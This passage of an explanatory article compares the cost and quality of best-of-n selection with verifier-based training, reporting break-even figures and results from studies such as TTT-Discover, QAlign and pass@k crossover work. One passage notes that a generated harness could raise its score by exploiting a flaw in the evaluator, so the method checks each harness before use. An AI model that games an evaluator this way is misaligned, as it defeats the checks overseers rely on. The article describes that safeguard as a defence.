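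At that rate, a developer who uses 1 unit of computation on training and 100 on inference could cut the total from 101 units to 20 by training ten times as much and using a tenth as much inference. If β orders of magnitude of training replace α orders of magnitude of inference, total computation is lowest when training's share is α/(α+β). That share is half when the trade is one for one, and two thirds with the figures for checks that take little computation. So a developer whose inference bill is many times its training bill should look for something to train.

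These figures are only a rough guide to training on a verifier's reward. They mostly describe larger models or longer pretraining, and Epoch AI notes that the calculation assumes developers can predict demand and haven't exhausted the known ways to trade training compute against inference compute.

Plans to use selection also affect which generator is worth building. The standard pretraining recipe, Chinchilla, uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter. It gives the lowest prediction error for a given training budget but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed inference budget, so a model half the size gets twice as many samples. The resulting formulas, called Train-to-Test scaling laws, favor much smaller models trained on far more text.

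In one comparison, Roberts and colleagues gave every model the same pretraining computation and the same inference budget. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best small model had 37 million parameters and had trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter. It could draw 27 samples, and at least one was right 49.9% of the time. The best model trained by the Chinchilla recipe had 455 million parameters and could draw only two samples, and it reached 27.3%. The smaller models did better on all eight tasks, though on some tasks neither kind of model reached 2%. They also did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks where the researchers tried it, although the best amount of extra pretraining was then smaller.

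All of these models had under a billion parameters, and the scores assume a perfect verifier. The inference budget is per query, so the laws don't give the query volume at which the approach becomes worthwhile. Still, they suggest that drawing sixteen samples from a generator designed to answer once uses more compute than necessary. A developer that pretrains its own models could lower the cost of selection by designing the generator for repeated sampling, without training on the verifier's scores, although a smaller generator would also be cheaper to train on those scores.

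Training and sampling can also make each other more valuable. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyzes a simplified model in which the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b). Halving the failures takes four times as many attempts if b is 0.5 and twice as many if b is 1. More training raises b until it reaches a limit set by how many very hard problems the task contains. Levi's rule is to train until b is near that limit, then put further compute into attempts. The model is a linear regression with a perfect verifier, so the rule is only a hypothesis about language models and can't be used to set a budget for them.

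With a flawed verifier, extra samples can eventually do harm, so there may be no n at which sampling matches the trained model. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) found that extra samples also did harm in a similar simplified model when the verifier was badly wrong. Even with an accurate verifier, they found that the advantage of sampling over collecting more training data shrank as tasks became harder.

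### Published figures for agents

Some researchers have calculated break-even volumes for agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps. These volumes are far lower than those above, partly because the training was cheap and partly because of what the researchers compared it with.

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to improve machine-learning programs by editing them, running them and reading the results. Collecting example runs from GPT-4o-mini cost $214.47, fine-tuning on them cost $79.20 and reinforcement learning cost only $29.14, for a total of $322.81. They divided this total by the saving per run, as in the formula above, and found that ML-Agent would pay for itself after 1,518 to 4,262 runs.

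The baselines were agents that used much larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, without further training. ML-Agent costs less than a cent per run, so most of the saving comes from using a smaller model. Quality also differed, with ML-Agent improving the starting programs by 16.4% on average, more than the agents using DeepSeek-R1 (7% to 13%) but less than those using GPT-5 (18% to 21%).

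Selection could instead take the best of 16 runs from the same 7-billion-parameter model before training. At a cent per run, this would cost at most $0.15 more per task than ML-Agent, so training would pay back after roughly 2,200 tasks or more. Including the cost of running 16 sets of machine-learning experiments would lower that number. But 16 runs might not be enough to match ML-Agent, because the untrained model's average improvement was at most 1.4%.

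Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) paid an upfront cost without training a model in *Inference-Time Distillation*. They ran an expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a few hundred tasks and stored what it did. At each step of a new task, they gave a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, the most relevant stored examples and had it propose three actions. If the three agreed, the agent took that action. Otherwise, it called the expensive model.

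On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the examples cost $29.50 and each task became $0.035 cheaper than using the expensive model for every step, so the method paid back after 843 tasks. It also raised the success rate from 89% to 96%. On AppWorld, where agents operate apps such as email and calendars, it paid back after 207 tasks against the same baseline, but the success rate fell from 82% to 66%. The method stores the expensive model's work in a database for reuse and leaves both models' weights unchanged, which makes it an alternative to both selection and training.

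### What makes selection cheaper

The company in the example generates sixteen programs even when the first one passes. If it stops at the first pass, a problem with a 17% pass rate takes an average of 5.6 attempts, capped at sixteen. The cost falls from $0.352 to about $0.12 per query, and the break-even volume more than triples, to about 490,000 queries. The effect is larger on easier problems. At a 50% pass rate, the average is two attempts, and training would take about two million queries to pay back.

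Stopping early is harder with a reward model, because even a high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. One rule is to keep drawing until a sample's rank among the generator's outputs exceeds a threshold u, where 0 is the worst and 1 the best. This takes 1/(1−u) draws on average, and the accepted sample has an average rank of (1+u)/2. Best-of-n has an average rank of n/(n+1), which the rule matches with an average of (n+1)/2 draws. The rule can therefore match best-of-16 with an average of 8.5 draws, which would double the company's break-even volume to about 300,000.

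However, these samples come one after another, while a batch of sixteen can run in parallel. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) propose a compromise with at most two batches. After the first batch, their method estimates how much a second would improve the best score. It also uses the time the first batch took to estimate the wait for a second, since a server that was slow a moment ago is probably still slow. It draws the second batch only if the expected improvement is worth the extra samples and the wait.

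Jacobson and colleagues simulated this with stored reward scores from four language models and three reward models. When delay wasn't penalized, the method matched best-of-40 with 10% fewer samples. An ideal version given each sample's true rank saved 25%, and fully sequential stopping could save almost 49%. When delay was penalized, the combined saving in samples and waiting ranged from nothing to 28%. It was close to zero if a large batch took no longer than a small one, and greatest if the server was so busy that time grew in proportion to batch size and the penalty for delay was high. They haven't tested the method on a live service, and the modest savings suggest that adaptive stopping will save much less for a busy chatbot than for an overnight job.

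A developer with many problems can also divide the attempts among them more efficiently. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that giving harder problems more attempts is often wasteful. If a problem has pass rate p, the chance that the first k attempts fail and the next one succeeds is p(1−p)ᵏ. For the tenth attempt, that is about 3.9% when p is 10%, but only 0.1% when p is either 50% or 0.1%, because the easy problem has almost certainly been solved already and another attempt at the very hard one will almost certainly fail.

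In practice nobody knows the pass rates in advance. Bae's best-tested method used a verifier and a related model's past results on the same problems to raise the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. Without such information, no method did better than taking the unsolved problems in turn. The gain also almost disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers. A reinforcement learning run has past results to use because it returns to the same problems repeatedly, while a service that receives new questions from users has none, so this method may lower the cost of training more than that of selection.

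For one-off problems, selection costs far less than training. If the company faced a single problem, it would have to draw over two million samples before selection cost as much as the $50,000 training run. Some researchers have still trained models on single problems. For a batch of 10,000 queries that will never recur, best-of-16 costs $3,520 and training costs $50,200.

Sarukkai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is a poor fit for agents that developers are still redesigning, because each redesign can make the last training run obsolete, and for urgent batch jobs, because training can take days. In both cases the model may not stay in use long enough to reach its break-even volume, even if it handles many queries per day.

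### What favors training

Latency often favors training even when selection costs little. A service using best-of-n has to wait for the slowest candidate or discard it. If one reply in ten takes more than a minute, a batch of sixteen contains at least one such reply 81% of the time. Checking adds to the delay, and the service can't show the user the first words of an answer before it has chosen one. On a full server, some of the sixteen also have to queue. However, if a trained model's replies are four times as long, one of them may take longer to generate than sixteen short replies in parallel.

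High volume has a much larger effect. Epoch AI cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating around 100 billion tokens per day. At 1,000 tokens per reply, that is 100 million replies a day. If all of them would otherwise have used best-of-16 at the example's prices, the $50,000 training run would pay back in about two minutes, and a $50 million run would pay back in a day and a half. Even if only one reply in a hundred needed selection, the $50 million run would pay back in five months. For a developer of that size, the cost of training is a serious obstacle only if the gain is small, the use is narrow or the model is about to be replaced.

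The strongest reason to train may be that the verifier isn't available when users ask their questions. A developer can train on thousands of mathematics problems with known answers, but users ask the model questions because they don't have the answers. Snell and colleagues faced this problem when they sorted questions by difficulty. Their first method required the correct answers, so they also tried a version that used a learned verifier's scores instead.

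A learned verifier makes v small in the formula, but the n needed to match the trained model can be very large, or there may be no such n. Choosing programs by Codex's own confidence, for example, gave only about a sixth of the improvement that tests gave. Bae found that most of the learned reward models he tested on hard problems barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. With a verifier that weak, best-of-16 takes sixteen times as much compute as a single sample and is hardly any better. Training can still use problems with known answers, provided that what the model learns from them carries over to users' problems.

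## Experiments that compare selection and training

The break-even formula depends on how many samples best-of-n needs to match the trained model, and researchers can only find that number by experiment. A fair experiment would give both methods the same starting model, verifier and total compute, but few researchers have run one. Most give both methods the same number of samples and leave out the compute used to update the weights, so they understate the compute that training uses.

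### How much of best-of-n one sample recovers

Distillation gives the most direct comparison because it trains a model to copy the output of selection. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained models on the backward term of the distillation objective alone and compared them with best-of-n sampling. Their first test used a version of GPT-2 that writes movie reviews and a classifier that scored how positive each review was. Best-of-n gave the best trade-off between score and drift. The distilled model came closest among the trained models and accounted for half of the best trade-offs that any of them reached. Fine-tuning on the outputs that best-of-n selected worked badly.

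In the second, harder test, Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, summarized Reddit posts, with n set to 100. Scores from one reward model were used for both selection and training, and a larger reward model graded the results. Best-of-100 scored highest at every sampling temperature. The distilled model clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning at low temperatures and roughly matched it at high ones.

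In one example from Amini and colleagues, the original model's summary of a post about a couple stuck in a rut scored 3.08, the reinforcement learning model's 4.59, the distilled model's 6.79 and the best-of-100 summary 9.18. One sample from the distilled model thus achieved 61% of the gain from taking the best of a hundred samples, and one from the reinforcement learning model achieved 25%. One post is weak evidence about the average, but the order is the same as in the full results at low temperatures.

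Most of the compute for training went into preparation. The method uses each output's rank among the original model's outputs, so Amini and colleagues drew 200 samples per prompt in advance. If each of the 10,000 training episodes used a different post, that is two million samples, as many as best-of-100 draws for 20,000 summaries. By the approximation in the last section, the reinforcement learning itself took only as much compute as drawing 40,000 samples. Preparation can take much less compute. In the movie-review test, drawing 32 samples per prompt took ten minutes on one GPU and gave competitive results. A larger n doesn't require more compute, because n appears only in the formula for the reward.

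Sessa and colleagues, whose algorithm needs three samples per prompt at each update, tested several of their design choices on news summaries. Weighting the forward and backward terms equally brought the model close to best-of-8 by both measures, while either term alone did well on only one. Repeatedly distilling best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept raising the score after direct distillation of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 had levelled off. On Google's Gemma 7B, their method achieved a higher reward for a given KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning at any of four penalty strengths. That experiment compares two ways of training, so it doesn't measure how many samples from the original Gemma would match one from the trained model.

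The same is true of *Faster WIND*, in which Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) reduced the compute needed for repeated distillation. They showed that repeated distillation approximately solves a game in which the model tries to produce replies that no other model would usually beat. Solving the game directly takes two replies per prompt and a judge that picks the better one. They ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a small preference model as the judge. The trained model scored 77.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, against 76.1% for a variant of the algorithm from Sessa and colleagues. On MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of ten, it scored 8.20 against 7.78. The three rounds need 120,000 replies. Generating them and training on each once would take about as much compute as best-of-16 uses on 30,000 queries, so any busy service would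 use little compute on this kind of training compared with running best-of-16 on all its queries.

It remains uncertain how closely a trained model can match best-of-n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that many studies have found best-of-n better than training on preferences. Amini and colleagues' results fit that pattern, since even a model trained specifically to imitate best-of-100 fell short of it. The n to use for such a model in the break-even formula is therefore well below 100, which makes its break-even volume correspondingly higher.

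### Training on a single problem

The comparison changes when the aim is one excellent solution to one hard problem. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, searches for such solutions using models whose weights never change. According to *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), a person gives the system a starting program, a description of the problem and an evaluator that gives any solution a numerical score. The system keeps a database of programs it has tried, favoring those that score well or differ from the rest. At each step, it puts a few of these programs and their scores into a prompt, and one of several Gemini models proposes edits. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and adds it to the database with its score.

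AlphaEvolve therefore stores everything it learns about a problem in its database, and each prompt to the Gemini models includes only a few of the stored programs. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) examines whether updating the weights during the search would work better. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the same problem the model has to solve.

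A run has 50 steps. At each step, the method chooses eight earlier solutions, and the model writes 64 attempts to improve each one, or 512 attempts per step. The evaluator scores them, and the method updates a small set of added weights (a *LoRA* adapter) before the next step. After 25,600 attempts, the method returns the best solution from the whole run. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate the cost at about $500 per problem on a commercial training service, or about two cents per attempt, including the updates.

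The search chooses which earlier solutions to start from using a rule adapted from AlphaGo's tree search. The rule gives priority to solutions that have already led to a very good one, with a bonus for those rarely tried. AlphaGo's rule used the average result of a move, but this one uses the maximum, because a starting point that leads to one record-setting program and 63 useless ones is still a good one.

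The training objective has the same preference. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so it gives nearly as much credit to a program that almost matches the record as to one that breaks it. TTT-Discover instead maximizes

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\kappa R}\right]$$

where R is the reward and κ sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose four attempts have rewards of 1.0, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.5. Relative to the average, the last two are ahead by 0.175 and 0.275, so ordinary training would reinforce both. With κ at 10, the corresponding advantages are about 0.07 and 1.9, and nearly all the credit goes to the best attempt. A value that suits one stage of training can be too large or too small at another, so the method adjusts κ for each starting solution by limiting how far the update would move the model.

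Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this with best-of-25,600, which uses independent attempts, and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Both methods left gpt-oss-120b unchanged and used the same number of samples.

One of their test problems is Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955. It concerns ways to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size. For each possible difference k, one counts the pairs, with one number from each set, that differ by k. The problem is to find how small the largest of these counts can be. As n grows, that minimum divided by n approaches a constant. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians had placed the constant between 0.379005 and 0.380927. A suitable step function proves a new upper bound, and a computer can check it almost immediately. The table also shows a related problem, the first autocorrelation inequality, where a step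 function again proves an upper bound and a lower value is better.

| Method | Generator | Erdős bound | Autocorrelation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | none | 0.380927 | 1.50973 |
| AlphaEvolve, second version | Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash, unchanged | 0.380924 | 1.50317 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b, unchanged | 0.380965 | 1.50719 |
| Best-of-25,600 | gpt-oss-120b, unchanged | 0.380906 | 1.51004 |
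| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b, trained on the problem | 0.380876 | 1.50287 |

TTT-Discover set a record on both the Erdős problem and the autocorrelation problem. On the Erdős problem, plain best-of-25,600 also beat AlphaEvolve and achieved about 40% of TTT-Discover's improvement over the human result. On the autocorrelation problem, best-of-25,600 didn't match the human result. On a second autocorrelation inequality, AlphaEvolve's bound remained the best, slightly ahead of TTT-Discover's.

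Training beat selection by a wider margin on GPU programs. A *kernel* is a low-level program that runs on a graphics processor, and GPUMode, a community of kernel programmers, had held a contest to write the fastest one for an operation in the protein-structure model AlphaFold. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds, the best of 25,600 independent attempts took 5,390, and TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161. On the older A100, the times were 4,532, 9,220 and 2,198, respectively, even though kernels were timed only on the H100 during training. In a second contest, TTT-Discover's kernels took about 1,670 to 1,710 microseconds, compared with around 2,300 for the best of 25,600 attempts, but they were no faster than the best human entry.

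These comparisons combine two changes, because TTT-Discover both trains the model and builds on earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated them on the first kernel contest, with 25,600 attempts in every run:

| Builds on earlier solutions | Training | Best H100 time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 5,352 |
| No | Average reward | 5,329 |
| No | Objective favoring the best attempts | 5,274 |
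| Yes | None | 2,061 |
| Yes | Average reward | 1,986 |
| Yes | Objective favoring the best attempts | 1,203 |

Training achieved almost nothing without search. Search alone made the kernel 2.6 times as fast, and adding the full training method sped it up by another factor of 1.7, enough to pass the human record. Ordinary reinforcement learning added hardly anything to search. These are single runs on one problem, and the researchers say that more tuning might help the weaker versions. Still, this table is better evidence about training than the comparison with best-of-25,600, in which gains from search are counted as gains from training.

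The comparison with OpenEvolve is weaker evidence because OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage. Its prompts grow very long, and the training service limited prompt and response together to 32,768 tokens. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that this limit cut off many of its responses, but they left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original program. The cut-off responses may explain why OpenEvolve did worse than independent sampling on the Erdős problem. Despite them, OpenEvolve scored 0.70 and 0.71 on two datasets in a biology task, removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, where TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and 0.73. The kernel results include no evolutionary baseline.

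Giving both methods the same number of samples also doesn't give them the same compute. If updating the model on an attempt takes three times as much compute as generating it, the compute for one TTT-Discover run would be enough to generate about 100,000 attempts from the unchanged model. The true number is lower, because updating only an adapter takes somewhat less compute. The extra attempts would probably not have let the unchanged model catch up on the kernel problem, where search without training had stopped improving, but they might have narrowed the gap on the Erdős problem, where independent sampling was already doing well.

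Another alternative to training is to search with a stronger unchanged model. In a past programming contest about planning production, TTT-Discover, which trains an open model, scored 848.41 million points. ALE-Agent, a search system using unchanged Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 models, scored 848.37 million. Both beat every human entry. Best-of-25,600 from gpt-oss-120b scored 772 million. So training brought an open model up to the level of search with stronger closed models, which is useful to someone who can't get or afford the closed ones.

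### Weights that serve one problem

TTT-Discover trains a model's weights for one problem, and each new problem requires another $500 run, so it doesn't amortize the training cost across problems. The run produces a kernel or a step function, which other people can check and use without the model, so the user can delete the trained weights afterwards.

This removes several of the usual worries about training. The model can forget unrelated skills, such as writing French, produce only one kind of solution, or earn a low average reward, as long as its best solution sets the record. The break-even volume doesn't apply either, since selection and training both spend their whole budget on one query. The user only has to compare which method finds the better solution for the money.

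But Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that the method currently works only for problems with continuous rewards, and they name sparse or pass-or-fail rewards as the most important direction for future work. A kernel that is 1% faster earns a slightly higher reward, so the model can learn from the first step. If a proof checker rejects all 512 attempts, the model gets no information about how to improve.

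*ThetaEvolve* reached similar conclusions with much smaller models and also found some gains that carried over to other problems. Wang and colleagues simplified AlphaEvolve to use one model, enlarged the database to 10,000 programs and made the weight updates optional, so they could run the same search with and without training on equal numbers of samples. Each step used 512 attempts. The evaluator penalized any program already in the database, because copying the best known program would otherwise earn a high reward.

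One experiment compared training with search alone on four open mathematical problems, using models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters and three runs each. Training beat search alone throughout. In a search without further updates, a trained model's results improved faster than the original model's, both on the problem it had trained on and on others. So the training had taught it something general about improving programs, and a developer with many similar problems could spread the cost of training over them.

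Search alone still performed very well. One problem is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached 2.63586 with its Gemini models. The 8-billion-parameter model beat that both with and without training, and the best result was 2.63598. The gain over AlphaEvolve on this problem therefore came at least partly from a better search procedure.

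When Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B, a model the same size as *ThetaEvolve*'s, it did slightly better than *ThetaEvolve*. On the first autocorrelation inequality, where a smaller bound is better, TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 in 25,600 attempts and *ThetaEvolve* reached 1.50681 in about 33,000. *ThetaEvolve* also reports a better bound, 1.50313, but obtained it by refining AlphaEvolve's solution.

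### Training the model that directs the search

Training can also change the model that guides the generator's search, instead of the generator itself. *HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The *executor* writes the solutions, and its weights stay fixed. The *proposer* writes the executor's *harness*, which includes its instructions, reusable procedures, software tools and settings such as when to restart a stalled search. On the circle problem, a tool might list the circles that overlap.

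In each round the proposer writes several harnesses, and the executor tries each one, starting from the best solution so far. The reward for a harness depends on how much of the remaining gap to a published reference result the executor closed. This reward trains only the proposer. The reward is noisy because the same harness can lead the executor to different solutions, so the method ignores very small differences between harnesses. It also checks each harness before use, because a harness could raise the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.

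The method beat OpenEvolve on all eleven benchmark tasks where Ma and colleagues compared them, with an unchanged 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as the executor. On the circle problem, it scored 2.64 and OpenEvolve scored 1.17. That baseline looks weak, since *ThetaEvolve* got above 2.635 from an unchanged model of about the same size, so much of the gap may come from OpenEvolve's search or its budget. On the Erdős problem, where lower is better, the method reached 0.380919, which beats the human result but not the 0.380906 that best-of-25,600 got from the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

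Ma and colleagues ran a more informative test by giving each approach the same number of attempts. Training the proposer gave better results sooner than training the executor or giving an untrained proposer a growing record of past attempts. Their harnesses also worked with other models. Using harnesses developed with smaller Qwen models, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the strongest reported system on nine of fourteen tasks.

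The executor is an unchanged generator by the definition used here, but its instructions and some of the code it uses come from a model trained on the evaluator's reward. The advantage over TTT-Discover is that people can read the harness, edit it or remove a suspicious tool, which they can't do with a change to the weights.

### Unchanged models that match trained ones

Some experiments found the opposite. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) compared a trained model with QAlign, a better way of sampling from the original model. QAlign has the same target as KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which is the original model's distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Training tries to approximate this distribution for all prompts with one set of weights, while QAlign approximates it for one prompt at a time without changing any weights.

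It starts with an ordinary reply y. It then picks a random position, keeps everything before it and has the model rewrite the rest, which gives a new reply y′. It accepts the new reply with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(r(y') - r(y))/\beta} \cdot \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

where r is the reward model's score, β is the same drift price as before and the vertical bars stand for length. If the lengths are equal, the method always accepts an improvement. With β at 0.5, it accepts a reply that scores 0.5 lower 37% of the time. After many repetitions, the replies it visits follow the target distribution. This is a standard technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. QAlign then takes the most common answer among those replies, or the most typical reply if the task has no short answer.

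With more samples, best-of-n relies ever more heavily on the reward model, mistakes included, whereas QAlign gets closer to a target that stays put.

Faria and Smith started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 trained only on example replies. They compared QAlign with that model after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the weights to favor the preferred reply in each of 271,000 pairs. QAlign used a reward model trained on the same preference data. Every method drew 1,024 samples per question, and the DPO model's answer was the majority vote among its samples.

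| Test | QAlign, unchanged model | DPO model, majority vote | Best-of-1,024, unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 58.0 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 87.8 | 87.9 | 74.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 51.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 62.5 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.4 | 76.2 | 59.3 |
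| Average | 67.1 | 65.6 | 53.5 |

This result is better described as a tie, though Faria and Smith say QAlign outperformed DPO. The DPO model was slightly ahead on three of the five tests, and most of QAlign's lead in the average comes from TruthfulQA. Without that test, the averages are 70.9 and 70.7. A tie is still notable because QAlign leaves the model's weights unchanged. Best-of-1,024 with the same reward model was far behind, and even a majority vote from the unchanged model, which ignores the reward model, averaged 62.3. A developer who tried only best-of-n would have concluded that training was much better.

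The comparison leaves out the compute for DPO training, about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations, but this hardly matters at 1,024 samples per question. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations to generate 1,024 samples of 300 tokens each, so the whole training run used as much compute as answering some 3,600 questions this way. The DPO model also had fewer errors when the budget was small. QAlign therefore shows that selection can match this kind of training in quality, but with more compute per question than most services would be willing to use.

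Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, removed the verifier as well. Their method, *power sampling*, also rewrites parts of a reply repeatedly, but it uses the generator's own probabilities as the score. It aims to sample each complete reply in proportion to its original probability raised to a power. With a power of 4, a reply that was three times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely. Power sampling takes the whole reply into account, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately and so can commit the model to a likely first step that leads only to unlikely solutions.

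Karan and Du compared power sampling with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, starting from the same small models. Power sampling nearly matched the trained models on mathematics and did better on some other tasks, including HumanEval, and its samples stayed more varied. The generator's own probabilities were thus a far better guide than they had been for Codex. However, power sampling uses more tokens on every query, and it can help only where the generator already tends to assign higher probability to correct solutions than to wrong ones.

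### Training a model for selection

A developer can also train the model on the verifier's reward and then use the verifier to select among its outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each sample separately, which can reduce the variety that makes selection useful, so the training should take the later selection into account.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, that means maximizing pass@n, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for a problem with pass rate p. Its slope shows how much the objective gains from a small increase in p:

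$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1 - (1-p)^n\right] = n(1-p)^{n-1}$$

For n = 32, the slope is about 31 when the pass rate is 0.1%, 6.5 when it is 5%, and 0.03 when it is 20%. Ordinary training has a slope of 1 on every problem. The new objective therefore gives the most weight to problems the model rarely solves and very little to those that 32 attempts would solve anyway. On the easier problems, the model can use some of its samples to try unusual approaches without losing much reward.

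Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, tested several versions of this idea on Google's Gemma 2B. On the MATH problems, they trained the model to do well when a learned verifier would choose among 32 samples. The results allow a rare comparison of training, selection and the two together:

| | One sample | Best-of-32 with the learned verifier |
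|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22% | 26.8% |
| Model trained for best-of-32 | 26% | 30.8% |

Selection alone added 4.8 percentage points, training alone added 4, and the combination added 8.8, so neither made the other redundant. The trained model was also better at a single attempt, even though it was trained to do well with 32 attempts. With a perfect verifier, a version trained on the true answers raised pass@32 from 60% to 67%.

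Ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32 on MATH. On HumanEval, pass@16 was 61.6% without training, 59.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 67.1% after training aimed at selection. Ordinary reinforcement learning could therefore be a waste of money for a developer who already has tests and plans to keep running them.

However, the training has to match the selection method. When a learned verifier made the final choice, the model trained with that verifier did best. Models trained to maximize pass@32 on the true answers improved much less, since a correct solution doesn't help if the verifier doesn't choose it. Conversely, the model trained with the learned verifier gained little in pass@32. A developer who later replaces the verifier may therefore lose part of the benefit, a risk that doesn't arise with an unchanged generator. The training also takes a lot of compute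 per problem, because it has to simulate best-of-32 to determine the reward.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar et al., 2024) trains a model for the selection method that will be applied to its outputs, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and changing only the reward. It replaces each reward with the output's rank among the original model's outputs, then transforms the rank to suit the selection method. For best-of-n, the transformed reward rises steeply near the top, so one outstanding output is worth more than several decent ones.

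*Max@k* objectives extend pass@k training to graded scores by maximizing the expected best score among k samples. Training rewards a sample only if it could raise the best score in its batch. TTT-Discover's objective has a similar effect, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that other researchers have used a version with fixed κ to improve pass@k in ordinary training. In the kernel contest, the best time with a fixed κ was 1,484 microseconds, nearly two thirds of the way from the best time with average-reward training to the best time when κ was adjusted during training.

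## What trained models gain over the models they started from

RLVR may only make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If so, best-of-n on the starting model can match the trained one, and the pass rates determine how many samples that takes. But if training lets the model solve problems that the starting model almost never solves, best-of-n will not match it with any feasible number of samples. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which happens, mostly by comparing pass@k before and after training.

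### The crossover

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems, the trained models were ahead at k = 1. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and overtook them, a reversal known as the *pass@k crossover*. One of their own training runs, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave these results on 821 competition problems that were not in the training set:

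| Training updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between updates 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 points on these problems, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points.

The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. One starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses could have inflated the starting models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the starting model answered 25 of these problems correctly, and its reasoning was valid at least once for 24 of them.

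They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Power sampling fits this account, since it nearly matched trained models by using the generator's own probabilities. Training a small model on the written reasoning of a much stronger one did raise the whole pass@k curve, but that kind of distillation brings in solutions from outside, whereas best-of-n distillation copies only the model's own best outputs.

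### Which crossovers hold up

Estimates of pass@64 and pass@65 come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. *When PASS@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) therefore uses a confidence band for the whole curve and counts a crossover only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

Yang tested nine public models at the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per reply. Only one met the standard, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of tests. Three of the four models that Yue and colleagues had used as their main evidence failed even without the correction. The curves may still cross for models that failed, because most of these comparisons used too few problems to detect a small loss. For one model, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem would have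 detected the estimated loss only 21% of the time, and a reliable test would have needed about 8,000 problems.

The token limit also matters, because a reply that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, 31% of one starting model's replies ran out, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained from it. The two models' curves didn't cross at that limit. They crossed at 16,000 tokens, but not by a statistically convincing margin, and crossed clearly at 32,000. In this case the short limit had understated what the starting model could do, and a fairer test supported Yue and colleagues' claim.

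Chen Yang then ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 samples per problem and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. In the table, a problem counts as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. The paper gives the losses, and the gains can be calculated from those and the difference between the two models' results at 128 samples.

| Trained model | Change at 1 sample | Change at 128 samples | Problems gained | Problems lost |
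|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | about 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | about 11 | 33 |
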